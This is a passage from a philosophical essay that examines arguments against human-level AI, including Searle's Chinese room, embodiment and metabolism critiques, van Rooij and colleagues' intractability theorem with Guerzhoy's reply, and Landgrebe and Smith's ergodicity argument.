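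## Understanding, bodies and living matter

A simulation of a brain might reproduce everything a person says and does and still lack something the person has. Some critics say it would lack understanding, and others say it would lack a body or a life of its own. Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior, so these critics contradict him only if the lack would change the simulation's behavior.

### The Chinese room

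In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, readers conclude that he did not eat it, even if this is never mentioned. Schank's programs could draw the same conclusion from stored information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts said that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, which he called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

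John Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains general information, the second a story and the third questions about it, and the symbols he sends back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. If they give him a story and questions in English, he answers equally well, but this time he knows what the words mean.

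A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room, Searle argued, so it doesn't understand the story either. A better program would not help, because he could follow its rules just as blindly. Causey, in *A Critique of Pure Computation*, defends the argument and sets out a short version of it:

- Programs are purely formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their shape or form.
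- Human minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
- Formal operations are not enough by themselves to produce contents.
- Therefore programs are not enough by themselves to produce minds.

The Chinese room is supposed to establish the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion, that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without understanding it, from a broad one, that human minds are not computational systems at all. Neither conclusion limits what a computer can do. The thought experiment even assumes that a program can discuss a text in Chinese as well as a native speaker, which no program could do in 1980. Someone who accepts the whole argument can still expect human-level AI in Chalmers's sense.

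Searle also agreed that the brain is a machine. He said that machines can think, since "we are precisely such machines". He thought that an artificial machine with neurons like ours could think too, and perhaps one made of other materials. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He believed that thinking depends on the causal powers of the brain's chemistry, much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of leaves. He did not identify those powers, so his theory gives no way to check whether some other material has them.

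### Whether the whole room understands

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland, whose objection Causey reports, points out that this doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A woman's heart is the size of a fist, though she is not. The memorized program may be a second system in the man's head that understands Chinese without his being aware of it. Searle had considered this and found it absurd. He said the only reason to believe in the second system is that it gives the right answers,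 and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding. That is a fair complaint, but his own evidence is that the English-speaking man notices no understanding of Chinese, which is also what we would expect if a separate system did the understanding.

He added that the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand, because a stomach has inputs and outputs and can be described as running a program. Chalmers's reply about the wall and WordStar also applies to stomachs, so one can accept that the room understands without accepting that a stomach does.

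Causey tries to close Copeland's gap with an argument modeled on Russian dolls. He supposes that the man contains several subsystems, each of which contains smaller ones, down to some that have no parts. He applies the Chinese room to each and concludes that none of them understands Chinese. However, at each level he considers only the complete set of subsystems and each member separately. With four subsystems, he checks only five of the fifteen possible groups, leaving out every pair and every set of three. A subsystem also cannot report that it understands nothing, as the man in the original story could. Showing that the smallest parts understand nothing proves little, since no single neuron in a native speaker's brain understands Chinese.

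Neither side has won this argument. The story doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding, and the systems reply gives no independent reason to think it has any.

### Robots and simulated brains

Another reply is that the computer fails to understand "hamburger" because it has never had any contact with hamburgers, and that it might understand the word if engineers put it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle noted that people who give this reply concede his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. The concession counts against strong AI as he defined it, but it is no problem for engineers who intend to build robots anyway. His robot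 example also again infers that the whole system doesn't understand from the fact that the man inside it doesn't.

Bodies also matter for behavior. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), a critique of the computational theory of mind, describes the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's work on how ants walk. The movements seem to require an elaborate controller, but a simple one is enough because the mechanics of the legs and the ground produce part of the movement. A simulation of the ant's nervous system alone would therefore not walk, and a simulated human brain without a body would not behave like a person. This objection only adds to the work, since engineers could give the simulation a robot body or a simulated one. Much of human intelligence also survives the loss of movement, since people paralyzed from the neck down still reason, plan and talk.

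The brain simulator reply comes closest to Chalmers's emulation argument. In this reply, the program copies the firing at every synapse (a junction between neurons) in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answers come out after the man has turned the right valves. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

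It is hard to know how far to trust this intuition. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so a man who turned one valve a second would need about three million years to turn each valve once. Few people can have a reliable sense of what such a system would understand. Someone watching charged particles cross the membranes of nerve cells would not expect a brain to understand anything either. Whatever one thinks about the pipes' understanding, the story starts from the assumption that they give the right answers, which is the behavior Chalmers asks of an emulation.

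Searle considered a robot that had a simulated brain and behaved indistinguishably from a person. He agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe the robot had a mind, until one learned that a formal program explained its behavior. Others suggested that future engineers might build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle objected only that this redefines AI as anything artificial that thinks.

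### Storms and calculations

Searle saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, since nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood.

A common reply is that a simulated calculation is a calculation. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator and multiplies 7 by 8, it gets 56, and the user can pay a bill with that answer. Searle wrote that his adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", which is the philosophers' word for the way thoughts are about things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI more strictly, as the view that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if". Under either description, the user can still pay the bill correctly.

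Whether a simulation can replace the original depends on what the original produces:

| Original | Output of the simulation | Can it do the original's job? |
|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | Figures for rainfall | No, nothing gets wet |
| Stomach | Figures for nutrients | No, nobody is fed |
| Furnace | Figures for heat | No, the house stays cold |
| Calculator | A number | Yes |
| Chess player | A move | Yes |
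| Thermostat | A signal to a real furnace | Yes |

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, argues that a computer can simulate thinking without thinking, just as it can simulate a furnace without heating a house. He believes that people overlook this only because thinking, unlike heat, is invisible to everyone except the thinker. But a computer that simulates a thermostat can be wired to a real furnace and keep a real house warm.

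Chalmers explains the difference in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), where he bases the study of the mind on causal organization, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another. According to *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, he holds that mental properties are causal invariants, meaning that any system with the same causal organization has the same mental properties. Digestion, by contrast, depends on the material. If surgeons replaced the parts of a stomach with metal ones that affected one another in the same pattern, the metal stomach would digest nothing. Chalmers thinks that minds would survive such a replacement, but Harnad and Searle disagree. The storm example cannot settle this, because it shows only that some properties depend on the material.

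A simulation of intelligent behavior can produce the real thing, just as a simulated calculator produces real sums. If a simulated mathematician writes a proof, other mathematicians can check it, and if it is valid, it is as good as anyone else's. The same goes for a translation, a diagnosis or a plan for a bridge. Nursing and carpentry also require a body, but the computer can send signals to something that moves, as a thermostat sends signals to a heater. Understanding in Searle's sense may be more like rain, which a simulation does not produce. If so, a simulation could write the proof without understanding it, and that would still be human-level performance at mathematics.

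### New uses for old things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a biological argument in 2022 that does deny AI human-level behavior. They hold that organisms find new uses for objects, including uses that no list fixed in advance could contain, whereas an algorithm can work only with possibilities that somebody has defined for it. For example, coins are made for paying, but people also use them to turn screws, scrape ice off windshields, steady wobbly tables and settle arguments. Nobody could complete the list, because a coin's uses depend on what people want and what else is at hand. If programs cannot find such uses for themselves, they will fail at something people do every day.

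However, a program does not have to contain a list of everything it can produce. Twenty-six letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ different texts of a hundred characters. Nobody has listed them, but some describe uses for a coin that nobody has thought of yet. Roli and his colleagues could fairly reply that producing texts is easy and the hard part is recognizing which uses would work. But then they need a reason other than the length of the list to think that no program can recognize them.

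Brain emulation is a particular problem for their argument. When someone first thinks of turning a screw with a coin, something happens in her nerve cells. If a computer can approximate what those cells do, an emulation of her brain could have the same idea, even though no programmer had told it about coins and screws. The argument therefore rules out emulation only if the brain finds new uses by a process that no computer can approximate. It has more force against projects such as Cyc, in which programmers tried to write down in advance what a computer would need to know.

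### Metabolism

Other critics think that only something like a living organism can have a mind. Bishop and Nasuto, who call their version "metabolic physicalism", hold that consciousness depends on a physical system that maintains itself, as a living cell does by constantly rebuilding its own molecules. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis". Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat. On this view, a low battery does not matter to a robot, which depends on engineers for its parts and repairs.

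Bishop and Nasuto argue that adding sensors or more complex behavior would not change this. They ask readers to imagine a mouse that looks for food and avoids predators exactly as other mice do but has no experiences, and they conclude that behavior does not guarantee a mind. As in the Chinese room, they assume the behavior from the start. They also allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical organization.

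Bishop and Nasuto cite an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues grew neurons from a rat's cortex on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding, and they conclude that living tissue is not enough without the organization of a whole organism. The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly, because the cultured neurons also lacked the structure of a rat's brain, which could explain the result just as well. It is also unclear what evidence of understanding the robot could have shown if behavior is no guide to understanding.

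They also argue that computation cannot produce consciousness because computation depends on an observer. Their example is an electronic gate whose output is 5 volts only if both inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 5 volts means "false". The example is correct, but the voltages are the same under both interpretations. A robot containing the gate would therefore move the same way, so the point has no bearing on how intelligently a machine can behave.

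### Whether organisms are machines

Bishop and Nasuto also defend the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that organisms are not mechanisms. Rosen's reason was that a living system is "closed to efficient causation", meaning roughly that whatever makes its parts is itself made inside the system. For example, enzymes in a cell drive the reactions that produce its molecules, including new enzymes. A car factory is not closed in this way, because its welding robots are made elsewhere. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie developed a mathematical version of the theory. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Louie proved that closure is all or nothing, so nobody could reach it by gradually adding parts to an ordinary machine.

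Even if the proof is correct, it concerns mechanisms in Rosen's sense, whose organization comes from outside. Chalmers calls any system of law-governed parts a machine, wherever its organization comes from. Bishop and Nasuto accept that each reaction in an organism is mechanistic, so an organism could be closed in Rosen's sense and still be a machine in Chalmers's. The slogan that organisms are not machines therefore does not contradict Chalmers's first premise.

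The proof also does not rule out a computer simulating an organism's behavior. To explain why adding parts never produces closure, Bishop and Nasuto point out that short straight lines can approximate a curve as closely as one likes without ever becoming a curve. For example, a regular 96-sided polygon drawn inside a circle has a perimeter within 0.02 percent of the circle's circumference. Chalmers needs only the approximation. Bishop and Nasuto can rightly insist that a simulated organism would not be alive, but it does not follow that it would behave less intelligently than a living one.

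In 2021 the roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin objected to the contrast between organisms and machines. They argued that people who deny that organisms are machines have an outdated picture of machines. A clock does one thing predictably, following a fixed design that somebody worked out in full. But a neural network gets its weights from training, and its behavior can surprise the people who built it. Bongard and Levin had also helped to make xenobots, which are tiny moving objects built from living frog cells, using designs that a computer found by simulated evolution, and are hard to classify as either machines or organisms.

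This is a good reply to anyone who infers from clocks and cars that machines must be rigid. It is less effective against Rosen's criterion, since a neural network does not make or repair the chips it runs on. Xenobots have a metabolism because their cells are alive, so at most they suggest that people could one day build a mind out of living tissue, which Searle already allowed for.

### If consciousness affects behavior

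In their conclusion, Bishop and Nasuto say that computation alone cannot achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the full replication of human intelligence in every domain of human life. Their reason depends largely on whether consciousness has effects in the physical world. If it does, they argue, a system that only computes cannot do everything a conscious person can. This is a claim about behavior, and if it is right, Chalmers is wrong about what a computer simulation of a brain could do.

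They mention several theories of how consciousness might have such effects, without claiming that any is correct. For example, the neurophysiologist John Eccles noted that whether a synapse releases its chemical signal depends partly on chance. He suggested that the mind acts on the brain by selecting among the outcomes that physics allows.

Even if consciousness affects behavior, something else might have the same effect. A lighthouse keeper may light the lamp every evening because he is worried about the ships, but a light sensor can turn it on just as reliably. Suppose Eccles was right, and a conscious intention raises the chance of neurotransmitter release at some synapse from 30 to 50 percent. If this effect depends in a regular way on the state of the person's brain and her surroundings, a program could follow the same rule and use random numbers to decide whether each release occurs.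 The simulation would behave differently only if the mind's influence followed a pattern that no program could approximate. Penrose offered an argument that the brain does something of this kind, but showing that consciousness affects behavior would not be enough to establish it.

Bishop and Nasuto also ask for more than human-level AI, namely a full replication of human intelligence. They accept that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can already reason, translate and summarize, and that in many practical settings nobody could tell the results from a competent person's work. A later system that did as well as an average person at every human task would be human-level AI by Chalmers's definition, even if nothing that happened to it mattered to it.

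## Two arguments that the needed model cannot be obtained

Someone can accept that the mind is physical, and even that thinking is a kind of computation, and still doubt that people will ever find a program that thinks as well as they do. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest argued with four colleagues that finding such a program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will find one by any method, because intelligence comes from systems that mathematics cannot describe well enough. Either argument, if right, applies to trained neural networks as well as brain emulation.

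### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-level AI by training a program on examples of human behavior. They make the job much easier than it really is. Ingenia can collect as many examples as needed, free of errors and irrelevant detail, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant computationalism, so at least one suitable program exists, namely the one that produces human behavior.

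Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution D, which describes how people behave in different situations. Situations and behaviors are both strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the length of a situation's description. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B*ₛ* is the smaller set of behaviors that a human might show in situation *s*. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning:

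- Given: a whole number K and a way of sampling from D.
- Task: find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

K stands for the memory available to store the program. The left side of the formula is how often A does something human-like, and |B*ₛ*| / |B| is how often a random choice would. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time, and A must beat that rate by ε(*n*). The engineer only has to produce such an A with probability δ(*n*).

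Both ε and δ can be tiny as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for long enough situations they are at least 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed number *d*. With ε(*n*) = 1/*n*² and situations 1,000 digits long, A would have to be human-like 5.0001 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement on purpose, reasoning that if even this problem is too hard, the real one must be harder.

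### What NP-hard means

Their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Van Rooij and colleagues express intractability formally as NP-hardness.

The best-known NP-hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to determine whether any combination of true and false for the simple statements in a formula of elementary logic makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed combination is quick, but for the hardest formulas, every known method of finding one takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the formula's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions, like SAT's, are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide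 a fast method for every problem in NP.

Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But nobody has proved this, so the Ingenia Theorem depends on a conjecture. This is a small weakness, because much of modern cryptography depends on similar conjectures.

### How the proof runs

Computer scientists often show that a new problem is hard by proving that a fast method for it would also solve an old problem already known to be hard. This is called a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues use an old problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. They say it has "no special connection to human cognition".

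In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives a supply of pairs, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* digits and a label *y* that is either 0 or 1. There is also a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Perfect: some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts the label correctly.
- Chance: no program of size at most *k* predicts the label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

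The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. The extra term in the second case shrinks quickly as the strings get longer. If δ is one half and the strings have 10,000 digits, the term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The two cases are very different, but there is no fast way to tell them apart if the usual conjectures are true.

Now suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

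1. Give the pairs to the learning method as if each string were a situation and each label were what a human did in it. Set K equal to *k*.
2. Test the program that the method returns on new pairs, and count its correct predictions.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

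If a perfect program exists, each attempt with the learning method has at least a small probability of returning a program that beats chance, so enough attempts will almost certainly produce one. With a 1 percent probability per attempt, for example, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is below 1 percent. If no short program beats chance, none of the returned programs will beat it when tested on enough new pairs. Repeating the method and testing the results would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost certainly correctly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning has none.

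### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem against the inference that human-level AI is feasible, or even inevitable, because cognition is computation. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They argue that calling human-level AI inevitable requires a method that is sure to find the right program in a realistic time, and that the theorem rules out any such method.

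Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the result to existing systems. They argue that because engineers produced these systems in months or years, the systems cannot be solutions to an intractable problem. They call them "decoys", which look human in casual tests but differ from people in exponentially many situations. They do not think engineers could avoid the problem by building vision, language and reasoning separately, because if building and joining the parts were both fast, the whole procedure would be a fast method for the original problem.

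That last step is sound if the theorem applies to human cognition. Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, denies that it does.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the engineer's problem, D is the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The reduction requires this broader definition because the learning method has to work on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behavior. A method that learned human behavior very well might fail on those pairs, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

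Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the mathematics of the proof describes human behavior, so one could replace it throughout with the labeling of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The same proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it. For readers who suspect that ImageNet might still be intractable, Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones by their average brightness, a task that is undoubtedly tractable.

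Human behavior, like the photographs, has a lot of structure. A person's move in a chess position will nearly always obey the rules of chess, and a picture that a person responds to will have the kinds of edges, surfaces and objects that pictures of the world have. A learner that exploits this structure does not need to handle arbitrary strings.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT in general is hard. In some formulas, every condition joins only two statements, such as "A or B". If A is false, B must be true, so a program can quickly follow a chain of forced choices without trying every combination. Someone who knows only that SAT is NP-hard cannot tell whether a given formula is of this easy kind.

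Letting D be arbitrary from the start would avoid the change of meaning. Guerzhoy says the proof would then be valid, but would show only that some functions are easy to compute and impossible to learn quickly from examples. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input by a short and efficient procedure, but nobody can learn to predict its output from examples.

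This also undermines the claim that the engineer's problem is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low standard for success make it easier, but having to handle every distribution may make it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues did not show that the first effect outweighs the second.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

Guerzhoy says that proving human behavior hard to learn would require, among other things, a mathematical description of that behavior, since a theorem about D needs a definition of D. He does not claim that the behavior is easy to learn or that such a proof is impossible. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that it matters that the existing proof covers only distributions a computer can sample from in polynomial time, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little, because it still allows distributions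 in which people constantly produce strings of gibberish.

A defender might instead look for a hard problem inside human behavior. People can carry out very complicated algorithms, so perhaps some of what they do is as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy has two doubts about this. First, people have little working memory and would usually need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the examples include what they wrote down along the way. Second, if the examples leave out the intermediate steps or other relevant information, the problem can be hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, if a person encrypts messages with a random secret key used only once, neither a machine nor a human observer can learn to predict them.

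The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. No learning method is best for every problem, but a method whose bias suits a problem can do well on it. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, which suits image recognition because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Nobody knows whether some bias suits human behavior as a whole. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find one, but says nobody has proved that they won't.

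Neerlandistiek's (2024) report of one of van Rooij's talks suggests a more careful statement of the result. It says she and her colleagues presented a theorem that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions are one way to give a learner an inductive bias. With that qualification, the theorem gives reason to doubt that a completely general learner would succeed, but it does not rule out success for a learner designed with people and their world in mind.

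In 2026, however, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They treat it as established that training human-level AI is intractable, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates it. They want to dissuade psychologists from using AI systems as substitutes for human participants or as ready-made theories of the mind, but they allow that a system may predict what people do in narrowly defined tasks. In the preprint they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way. In the published article they changed this to "cannot realistically" and added that they meant cognition across all domains.

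The remark about the sun does not follow from the theorem, even if the theorem applies to people. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit. It does not determine how many years any particular problem would take.

### Hard in the worst case

Guerzhoy's objection reflects a general limit on such results. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a standard mathematical definition of learning makes two worst-case demands. The learner must be able to learn every function in some class, and must do so whatever distribution the examples come from. A proof that no fast learner meets both demands shows that every fast learner fails for some function and some distribution, but it does not show that any of them fails on human behavior.

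Proteins are a useful comparison. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain is very hard if the chain can be anything. The program AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, explains that evolution found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Natural proteins fold reliably because organisms whose proteins didn't would have died. The post also cautions that an island's existence does not make it easy to reach without a vast amount of prior work. Human behavior may be another such island, but somebody would have to show that, and reaching it could still take a great deal of work.

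Research on the mind offers some reason to expect an island of tractable cases. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), which van Rooij co-wrote, begins with the puzzle that choosing a rational action is NP-hard or worse in some cases, yet people have to act within seconds. Human brains evidently manage, either because the situations they meet are easier than the worst ones or because people settle for less than the best action. Either way, the general difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to what a physical system can do with the cases that arise.

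The low bar also makes the theorem hard to apply to existing systems. Van Rooij and colleagues say that current AI fails to meet even this bar. But suppose the situation is a written message and the behavior is a reply of a hundred characters. So few strings of that length are sensible replies that a random choice almost never succeeds. A chatbot that replied sensibly to one message in a thousand would therefore be far above chance, and current chatbots do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the bar applies to situations of unlimited length, and that no test of a finite system can show success at all lengths. That is correct, but then the theorem also sets no limit on how well a system can do in situations of the length people meet in their lives.

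The argument still shows that even if human thinking is computation, it does not follow that anyone can find the program by collecting enough examples. The hash function is also computation, and collecting examples does not reveal its program. Anyone who expects machine learning to succeed therefore needs evidence beyond computationalism itself that human behavior is learnable.

### Systems without a usable model

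In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and a paper of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible however fast computers become. They are strict materialists, so they think the mind is entirely physical. They reason that a computer can only carry out algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. This argument does not rely on a theorem about computing time.

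According to Landgrebe and Smith, that system is the whole human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They call it "complex", meaning that it evolves, takes in and gives off energy, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. A complicated machine, such as a jet engine, need not be complex in this sense. They accept that complex systems can be partially modeled, citing large language models, which capture most of a language's syntax, but they deny that anyone could model a complex system's total behavior.

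### Ergodicity and the gamble

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. With X(*t*) for the quantity at time *t* and E[X] for its average over all cases, the condition is:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(*t*) d*t* → E[X] as T grows without limit

Rolling a fair die satisfies the discrete version of this. One person who rolls it ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who roll it once each. Now suppose each person draws and keeps one of two trick dice, one that always lands on 1 and one that always lands on 6. The average across people is still about 3.5, but each person's own average stays at 1 or 6. This process is not ergodic, and somebody who studied only one player would learn nothing about players with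 the other die.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from Ole Peters, who published it in 2019. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. For a player who starts with $100, two rounds can go in four equally likely ways:

| First round | Second round | Wealth after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | $225 |
| Win | Lose | $90 |
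| Lose | Win | $90 |
| Lose | Lose | $36 |

The four results average $110.25, a gain of 5 percent per round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But three of the four players have lost money. A typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5 percent per round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

The gap grows if they keep playing. After 100 rounds the average across all possible players is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players have more than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average. A player who keeps betting because she expects her own money to grow by the average 5 percent per round will probably lose almost all of it.

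### From the gamble to machine learning

Engineers train a network by reducing its average error on a set of examples. With *f* for the network, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* for the inputs and correct outputs, and ℓ for a measure of error, they reduce:

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + ... + ℓ(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*)]

The goal is a low average error on the cases the network will handle in use. The average error on the examples is a good guide to this if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that for human behavior they never do, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so situations unlike those in the data keep arising. Even very good results in training and testing therefore don't guarantee good results afterward.

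This is a real problem, which engineers call distribution shift. A program trained on a city's traffic before the main bridge closed will give bad advice the morning after the closure. But Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no possible learner can cope with such shifts, and their argument has two gaps.

Low error in training does not prove that a system will cope with new conditions, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that it will fail. A driver who moves from Lyon to Montreal has no guarantee that her habits will suit the new roads, and she still drives tolerably well on the first day.

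The other gap is that past data may or may not mislead a learner, depending on what it learns from them. In the gamble, a program that observes only the first round and learns that players have either $150 or $60 will be badly wrong about round 100. But a program that learns from the same data that each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 will be right about round 100 and round 1,000, and can work out that most players will be ruined. This is possible because the rule for each round never changes, even though the process is non-ergodic in wealth.

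Landgrebe and Smith foresee this reply. They warn that one can model the gamble only because it is so simple, and that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that modeling requires. Their argument then depends entirely on the absence of such patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Human life contains many recurrent patterns, such as grammar, arithmetic, office routines and turn-taking in conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith concede this for syntax. The dispute is then about how much of intelligent behavior follows patterns that a learner could pick up, which is a matter of degree that no definition of ergodicity can settle.

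### What a large enough network can represent

Defenders of neural networks sometimes answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of it in 1989. It concerns networks with a single layer of nodes between input and output, which calculate:

*g*(*x*) = C · σ(A · *x* + *b*)

Here A contains the weights on the inputs, *b* a constant for each node, and C the weights on the nodes' outputs. Each node applies σ to the sum of its weighted inputs and its constant. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network of this form stays within that margin of *f* throughout the range. The argument is that if intelligent behavior is a function from what a person perceives to what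 she does, a large enough network can reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits of the theorem. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite number of examples will find them. It covers a fixed range of inputs, while people live in surroundings that keep changing. And it applies only if there is a fixed function to approximate, which they deny for complex systems.

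The point about training is correct and important. Van Rooij and colleagues make the same point in a different way, since their engineer knows that a suitable program exists but cannot find it. The second limit also matters, because a network that matches a wave closely between 0 and 100 may give nonsense at 200.

The third is less convincing. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, yet there may still be a fixed function from her whole history to her answer, or to the probability of each answer, as in a lookup table of all possible histories. The defenders of neural networks still have a problem, though, because no complete history happens twice, so a learner has to generalize from histories that all differ from the one at hand. The difficulty is again whether anyone can learn the function, and the universal approximation theorem does not help with that.

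### Specifying a brain

The argument from simulation relies on Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the principle holds, a computer can simulate a brain without anyone having to extract patterns from behavior. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could simulate the brain's physics if somebody supplied the equations and the starting state, but they say nobody will ever supply them.

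In quantum mechanics, a closed system's state changes according to U(*t*) = e^(−iH*t*/ħ), where ħ is a physical constant and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the energy of all the particles and their interactions. To use the formula for a brain, someone would have to write down H and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ particles. They would also have to include the body and surroundings, because a brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them and so is not a closed system.

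The starting state is too large to store. Even at one byte per particle, which is far too little, it would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte disks. Writing out the quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible values each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to store. A quantum computer could hold such a state without writing it out, but somebody would still have to measure it in a living brain.

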